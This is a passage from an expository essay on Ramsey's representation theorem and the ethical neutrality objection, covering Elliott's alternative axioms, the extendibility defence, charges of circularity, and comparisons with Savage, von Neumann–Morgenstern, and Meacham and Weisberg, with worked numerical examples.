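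Consider four possible worlds. Ann gets a holiday in two of them and no holiday in the other two. Within each pair, a coin tossed long ago and far away landed heads in one world and tails in the other. Ann does not care about the coin, so she values the two holiday worlds equally, and likewise the two without a holiday. The experimenter asks her to compare these gambles:

(holiday and heads if heads; no holiday and tails if tails)

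(no holiday and heads if heads; holiday and tails if tails)

Let x be the utility of either holiday world, y the utility of either world without one, and z her credence in heads. If she is indifferent, then

xz + y(1 − z) = yz + x(1 − z)

and, as in the swap test, z must be 1/2 because x and y differ. With x = 80 and y = 20, both gambles are worth 50 to her. If her credence in heads were 0.6, they would be worth 56 and 44.

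This is Ramsey's algebra, but it no longer depends on P being neutral. Bob, the football supporter, passed Ramsey's swap test with a credence of only 1/4 in a win. An evening at the pub is worth 10 to him if his team wins and 6 if it doesn't, so on Elliott's method the experimenter may not treat these as interchangeable. She has to improve the losing evening at the pub, perhaps with a free meal, until it is also worth 10. She must also improve the losing evening at home until it is worth 7, as much as a winning evening there. The two gambles are then worth

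(pub and win if win; improved home and no win if not) = 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 7 = 7.75

(home and win if win; improved pub and no win if not) = 1/4 × 7 + 3/4 × 10 = 9.25

Bob prefers the second, which correctly shows that his credence is not one half. The test works even though the result matters a great deal to him.

It also makes a suitable proposition easier to identify, because the experimenter needs to know only Ann's ranking of the four worlds and her attitude to the two gambles.

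Elliott compares gaps in the same way. The gap between w1 and w2 is at least as large as the gap between w3 and w4 if Ann likes (w1 if P; w4 if not) at least as much as (w2 if P; w3 if not). If a gamble pairs P with a world where P is false, or not-P with a world where P is true, Elliott replaces that world with an equally valued one where P has the required truth value. The two gambles may use different half-believed propositions.

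This works only if the right worlds exist. Elliott replaces Ramsey's first axiom with GRS 2, which requires that for any two worlds there is a half-believed proposition that is true in some world equal in value to the first and false in some world equal in value to the second. The two worlds can be the same, so every world must have another of equal value that differs from it on whether some half-believed proposition is true. Another of Elliott's nine axioms states the assumption Ramsey left off his list, that a proposition that passes the test with one pair of prizes passes with every pair.

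Elliott proves in Theorem 1 that if Ann's preferences satisfy all nine axioms, some utility function matches both her ranking and the sizes of the gaps in it. This function is unique except for its zero and unit. For Theorem 3 he adds the condition, which Ramsey also assumed, that a proposition's credence is the same whichever prizes are used to measure it. Exactly one credence function, with values from 0 to 1, then makes the utility of every two-prize gamble the credence-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. It is unique partly because Elliott stipulates that a proposition certain to be true gets 1 and a contradiction gets 0.

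These credences need not obey the laws of probability. For example, Theorem 3 allows Ann to be more confident of rain and wind than of rain. If she is also indifferent to the order in which the experimenter describes a gamble's prizes, her credences in P and not-P add up to 1. A further condition ensures that she never believes a proposition more strongly than something it implies. Elliott found it hard to guarantee the rest of the laws without either assuming them outright or using gambles with more than two prizes. He accepts this because ordinary people's beliefs are probably not coherent anyway, but it would not have satisfied Ramsey, who aimed to establish the laws of probability.

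### Has neutrality gone?

Elliott's approach keeps part of the old notion, as one of his footnotes shows. He calls P "ethically substitutable" at a given level of value if P is true in some of the worlds Ann values at that level and false in others, and she finds the whole group of those worlds equally good with P added or with not-P added. GRS 2 implies that there is at least one such proposition, provided that she values any group of equally good worlds as much as its members. Elliott considers this harmless, since it requires only two equally valued worlds, one where P is true and one where it is false.

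He is right that substitutability is much weaker than neutrality, even local neutrality. P is neutral for Ann only if she doesn't mind a change in P alone, whereas P can be substitutable if other changes make up for it. A win for Bob's team is substitutable at the level of 10 units because a loss with a free meal is just as good for him, but the win is not neutral for him.

Elliott's main argument for GRS 2 is that for almost any world with coin tosses in it, there should be another in which some distant fair coin landed the other way but everything the agent cares about is the same. This assumes that the coin is locally neutral, meaning that the agent does not care how it lands in that world. When the assumption fails, another difference between the worlds may compensate for the change in the coin. So Elliott has removed neutrality from the theorem, but the best case for his axiom still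 relies on propositions that people do not care about in particular settings.

The distant coin also makes the gambles strange. Ann is asked to consider getting a holiday if the coin landed heads, yet the toss had no real effect on anything in the worlds that serve as prizes. She can perhaps say which arrangement she would prefer to be true, as on Bradley's reading of Ramsey, but no experimenter could offer it to her. Elliott admits that complete worlds are too detailed for anyone to think about. He notes that a similar theorem holds with less specific propositions as outcomes, though each prize must still specify whether P is true.

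GRS 2 is false if some world has no equal in value, or if every half-believed proposition has the same truth value in that world as in all its equals. Elliott expects such cases to be rare. Some comparisons of value differences involving that world would be undefined, but the others would stand. He thinks one could probably prove a weaker theorem that leaves some utilities open or confines them to a range. Ann could still rank the world against the rest, and if the others are close enough together in utility, its rank would fix its utility quite closely. The problem would be worse for someone with very few ties in her ranking, because the experimenter would have few equally valued worlds to use.

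Other philosophers have taken little notice of the theorem. Elliott's article has only five citations in the Scopus database, and he developed the later version himself, in his 2024 book. The original theorem requires infinitely many outcomes, partly because every gamble must be exactly as good as some outcome. In the later version, a gamble can instead be exactly as good as a gamble on a half-believed proposition, so a finite set of outcomes is enough.

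He also covers gambles that have no exact match. Suppose a gamble gives Ann a prize worth 100 if P is true and one worth 0 if P is false, and she ranks the gamble below an outcome worth 60 and above one worth 50. Her credence in P is then between 0.5 and 0.6.

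## What does the objection do to the argument that rational agents maximize expected utility?

Many philosophers have used representation theorems to argue that a rational person must maximize expected utility. With Ramsey's theorem, the argument goes like this:

1. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as maximizing expected utility, with some credence function and some utility function.
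3. So we can represent any rational agent as maximizing expected utility.
4. The credences and utilities in this representation are the ones she really has.
5. So a rational agent maximizes expected utility.

Step 2 is the theorem. The neutrality objection threatens step 1, because the axioms include the claim that the agent has an ethically neutral proposition. People who state the argument often leave out step 4, which has other problems.

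### An agent who cares about everything

As Elliott notes, rationality does not require agents to satisfy the first axiom. Someone who cares about every proposition may have odd tastes, but that does not make her irrational. She can even maximize expected utility perfectly.

Suppose the only three open questions in Clara's world are whether a coin lands heads, whether it rains, and whether she gets a letter from her sister. Heads is worth 1 to her, rain 2 and the letter 4, and these values add up, so her eight possible worlds are worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. She believes heads to degree one half and ranks all gambles by their expected utility. But she has no ethically neutral proposition, because changing whether a proposition is true always moves her to a different world, and no two of her worlds have the same value. She also violates Elliott's replacement for Ramsey's axiom, which requires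 every world to have another of equal value.

So Clara maximizes expected utility without satisfying the axioms. The objection removes a premise of the argument, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the objection doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

The loss matters most for agents who don't maximize expected utility. Dan has the same tastes as Clara, but he ranks each gamble by its worst possible result. On a dry day, he compares a gamble that gives him the letter if the coin lands heads with one that never does. The worst result of both gambles is a world worth 0, which he gets if the coin lands tails, so he is indifferent between them. Clara values the first gamble at 2.5 and the second at 0.5.

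Ramsey's theorem gives us no way to criticise Dan. His preferences are transitive, and the axioms about equal gaps in utility are either structural or, since he has no neutral proposition, vacuously true of him.

If there were even one neutral coin, Dan would violate axiom 2. He would be indifferent between getting the letter if the coin lands heads and getting no letter, because the worst result is the same. By Ramsey's definition, the gap in value between the letter and no letter would then equal the gap between no letter and no letter, which is zero. But Dan prefers having the letter. So whether we can use the theorem to show that Dan is irrational depends on whether there is some coin he doesn't care about, which seems a strange thing for his rationality to depend on.

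### Must rational preferences be extendable?

The usual defence of structural axioms is that a rational agent's preferences need only be "coherently extendible", meaning that we could add preferences until all the axioms held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces this idea to Jeffrey and attributes it to most decision theorists. They use it mainly for the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Many deny that reason requires her to have an opinion about everything. Joyce has defended applying the idea to structural axioms generally.

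Clara passes this test if she has no views about other coins. We can add a distant coin that she doesn't care about, which splits each of her eight worlds into two of equal value, and then add whatever further outcomes the other axioms need.

Dan's preferences don't meet the extendibility requirement. He is indifferent between two gambles that differ only in what he gets on heads, although he prefers one of those results to the other. An expected utility maximizer could be indifferent in this way only if her credence in heads were zero. Dan does the same with tails, and his credences in heads and tails cannot both be zero. Adding more preferences won't change this, so if reason requires extendibility, Dan is irrational after all.

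The best argument that reason requires preferences to be extendable to a complete and consistent set is an analogy with belief. A person may have no opinion on many questions, but if the opinions she does have cannot be extended to such a set, they already conflict. Perhaps preferences that cannot be extended conflict in the same way.

The analogy works less well for neutrality than for completeness. Suppose Clara cares about every coin there is, however distant. Her attitudes already cover any coin we might add, so giving her a neutral one would mean changing her preferences. She still maximizes expected utility, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also argues that a theory should not force an agent to rank things she is certain cannot happen, which counts against adding a coin she is sure does not exist.

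The defence is stronger when combined with Elliott's axiom. We could add a biscuit worth 1 to Clara, so that tails with a biscuit is exactly as good for her as heads without one. She can still care how every coin lands, provided that something else could make up for the result. This demand is much weaker, but it still assumes that something could compensate her, which rationality does not obviously guarantee.

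### Measuring attitudes and justifying a theory

Bradley thinks much of the trouble comes from confusing two uses of a representation theorem. If we read the axioms as conditions of rationality, the theorem is meant to show that anyone who accepts them is committed to expected utility theory. The axioms can also be read as conditions of measurability, in which case the theorem specifies when an agent's choices are orderly enough to fix numbers for her beliefs and desires.

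Bradley finds Ramsey's theorem "not particularly helpful" for justifying the claim that rational agents maximize expected utility. He thinks few people would accept its axioms as requirements on rational preference unless they already accepted expected utility theory. His main example is the axiom that equality of gaps in value is transitive. Ramsey defined equal gaps through gambles, so the axiom is a complicated condition on choices between gambles, even though it looks harmless. Bradley sees no reason to accept it except that it makes talk of differences in value meaningful.

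The axioms "do much better" as conditions of measurement. If Clara has no neutral proposition, Ramsey's method doesn't work on her, just as a mercury thermometer doesn't work below the freezing point of mercury. This doesn't count against either Clara or expected utility theory. This view of the axioms also fits Ramsey's description of his theory as a useful approximation in psychology. Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, reports the philosopher D. H. Mellor's warning against reading Ramsey as prescribing how people should act.

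Even so, the objection weakens the argument somewhat. Elliott asks whether people who violate the first axiom have any degrees of belief at all, if Ramsey's method defines them. And a proof that covers only people with an ethically neutral proposition cannot show that everyone's degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability.

### The charge of circularity

Even if everyone had a neutral proposition, critics could still object that Ramsey assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The swap test shows that a credence is one half only if the agent weighs prizes by her credences, and the definition of equal gaps relies on the same assumption. Ramsey acknowledged that in his system value is "actually defined by means of mathematical expectation" for beliefs of degree one half. He took this as a reason to expect that the resulting scale would suit other degrees of belief too.

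Ramsey's definition of utility hides caution about risk. Suppose we could measure Ann's enjoyment directly, and laundry gives her 0 units, a walk 40 and a concert 100. She is cautious, so she finds the walk exactly as good as an even chance of the concert or the laundry. Ramsey's method then gives the walk a utility of 50, just as it would for an expected utility maximizer who enjoys the walk at 50. Because Ann's utilities already reflect her caution, the theorem can't show why such caution would be irrational.

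The definitions don't guarantee that different pairs of prizes would give Ann the same credence in rain, so Ramsey had to assume it.

Bradley thinks it "quite wrong" to accuse Ramsey of presupposing what he needs to show, because Ramsey's task was to measure belief, taking the theory as given. All measurement relies on some theory. But Bradley concedes that Ramsey weakens his case that probability is the logic of partial belief by not arguing for the expected utility formula. The charge succeeds against step 1 of the argument above but does little to undermine Ramsey's method of measurement.

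### How far Elliott's theorems go

Elliott's theorems do without the neutrality axiom, but he did not intend them to repair the argument. He describes his axioms as conditions for measurement and says that he is "not directly interested" in foundations for a theory of how people should choose. Some of the axioms, such as transitivity, are plausible requirements of rationality, but his replacement for Ramsey's first axiom is not.

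The theorems also prove too little, because they cover only gambles with two prizes and allow credences that break the laws of probability. Suppose one of three horses is certain to win, but Ann has a credence of 0.2 that each will win and 0.8 that each will lose. Elliott's axioms allow this, even with his extra condition that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. If Ann is offered a gamble with a different prize for each winning horse, each worth 100 to her, she is certain to get something worth 100. But weighting each prize by her credence that its horse will win gives 3 × 0.2 × 100 = 60. The expected utility formula fits her choices between gambles with two prizes but undervalues this gamble with three.

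Elliott shows that if an agent's credences also respect implication, his axioms yield a version of Choquet expected utility theory. Unlike the standard theory, Choquet theory allows weights that do not behave like probabilities. Elliott considers this permissiveness an advantage of his theorems, since ordinary people do not maximize expected utility in every choice. That is reasonable as a view about measurement, but anyone who wants to prove that rational agents maximize expected utility needs further axioms about complex gambles, and must defend those axioms as requirements of reason.

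### Savage and von Neumann and Morgenstern

Most decision theorists have followed Savage rather than Ramsey, and Bradley agrees that Savage's theorem is much better for justifying expected utility maximization. Savage chose axioms that are plausible before one accepts expected utility theory. His "sure-thing principle" implies that if two acts have the same result when C is true, one should choose the act with the preferred result when C is false. This is enough to criticise Dan, whose two gambles have the same result on tails, for not bothering to choose the one with the better result on heads.

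Savage's assumption of state-independence requires far more neutrality than Ramsey's axiom, since it in effect treats every proposition about the state of the world as neutral, while Ramsey needs only a few neutral propositions. Bradley's counterexample to state-independence is hot chocolate, which is delightful on a cold evening and sickly in the summer heat. Savage also assumes that some acts give the same outcome in every state, even a state that makes the outcome impossible.

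State-independence affects the credences as well. Suppose Ann believes to degree one half that it will rain, and every outcome is worth twice as much to her in the rain. She will rank acts exactly as if her credence in rain were 2/3 and the weather made no difference to the outcomes:

1/2 × 2u(x) + 1/2 × u(y) = 3/2 × (2/3 × u(x) + 1/3 × u(y))

Here x is what she gets if it rains, y is what she gets if it doesn't, and u is the utility of an outcome in dry weather. Savage's theorem would assign her a credence of 2/3. Someone who rejects Ramsey's theorem over its neutrality assumption therefore has a stronger reason to reject Savage's.

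In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theory of utility that avoids the problem of measuring belief by taking probabilities as given. Its options are lotteries, such as a 50% chance of a concert and a 50% chance of laundry. The theory does not need a half-believed proposition, but it still assumes neutrality because it defines a lottery only by its prizes and their probabilities. Whether a coin or a die decides the result makes no difference. An agent who prefers winning on heads to winning on tails has a preference that the theory cannot express. Elliott finds the same hidden assumption in later theorems by several authors, including Gérard Debreu and Peter Fishburn.

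The pleasure of gambling raises a related worry. According to Zappia, the economists William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall rejected expected utility because they saw no way to separate this pleasure from the value of the prizes. Ramsey's swap test partly addresses the worry, since both options are gambles and any pleasure from gambling is the same in each. But his measure of credence compares a gamble with a sure outcome, and a neutral proposition does not remove the pleasure of gambling from that comparison.

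### Being represented as a maximizer and being one

Even if every axiom were a requirement of reason, the argument would still need step 4. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this step fails for all theorems of this kind. In their example, drinking a glass of good whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given what he actually believes and wants, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. As long as his preferences fit those of some possible maximizer, perhaps a puritanical one, he satisfies every axiom without maximizing his own expected utility.

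To close the gap, we need to assume that the credences and utilities in the representation are the agent's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if this is a claim about psychology, we have no evidence for it, because we have never met anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. If it is true by definition, then everyone who has credences and utilities already maximizes expected utility, and there is no point in telling them that they should. The weaker claim that rational agents behave as if they maximized expected utility means only that their preferences should satisfy the axioms, which was the first premise.

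David Christensen tried to replace the assumption with the norm that if you are more confident of B than of A, you should prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. Meacham and Weisberg object that numbers that are not probabilities can also satisfy this norm. For example, we can replace each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Credences of 0, 1/2 and 3/4 become −1, 0 and 2, and the propositions stay in the same order.

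Christensen's norm is that an agent who is more confident of A than of B should prefer a prize if A to the same prize if B. This norm also needs neutrality, because it is plausible only for prizes whose value doesn't depend on A or B. For example, even if Ann is more confident of rain than of sunshine, she should still prefer a picnic if it is sunny to a picnic if it rains.

Meacham and Weisberg's criticism also limits Bradley's more favourable verdict on measurement. They cite evidence that people's choices regularly depart from expected utility theory. For example, many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. Ramsey's method relies on the theory, so it is only as accurate as the theory is. Elliott, however, thinks the theory is plausible for preferences formed after careful reflection.

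The conclusion that rational agents maximize expected utility doesn't depend on Ramsey's argument. Meacham and Weisberg would defend it as we defend claims in ethics, by weighing its advantages and comparing it with our judgements about cases. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines whether people who violate the theory could end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts from dominance, which says roughly that one should prefer an option that is better however things turn out. He takes probabilities and utilities as given, so he needs no neutral proposition to derive them. But he then has to explain where the numerical utilities come from, which is what Ramsey introduced neutral propositions to do.
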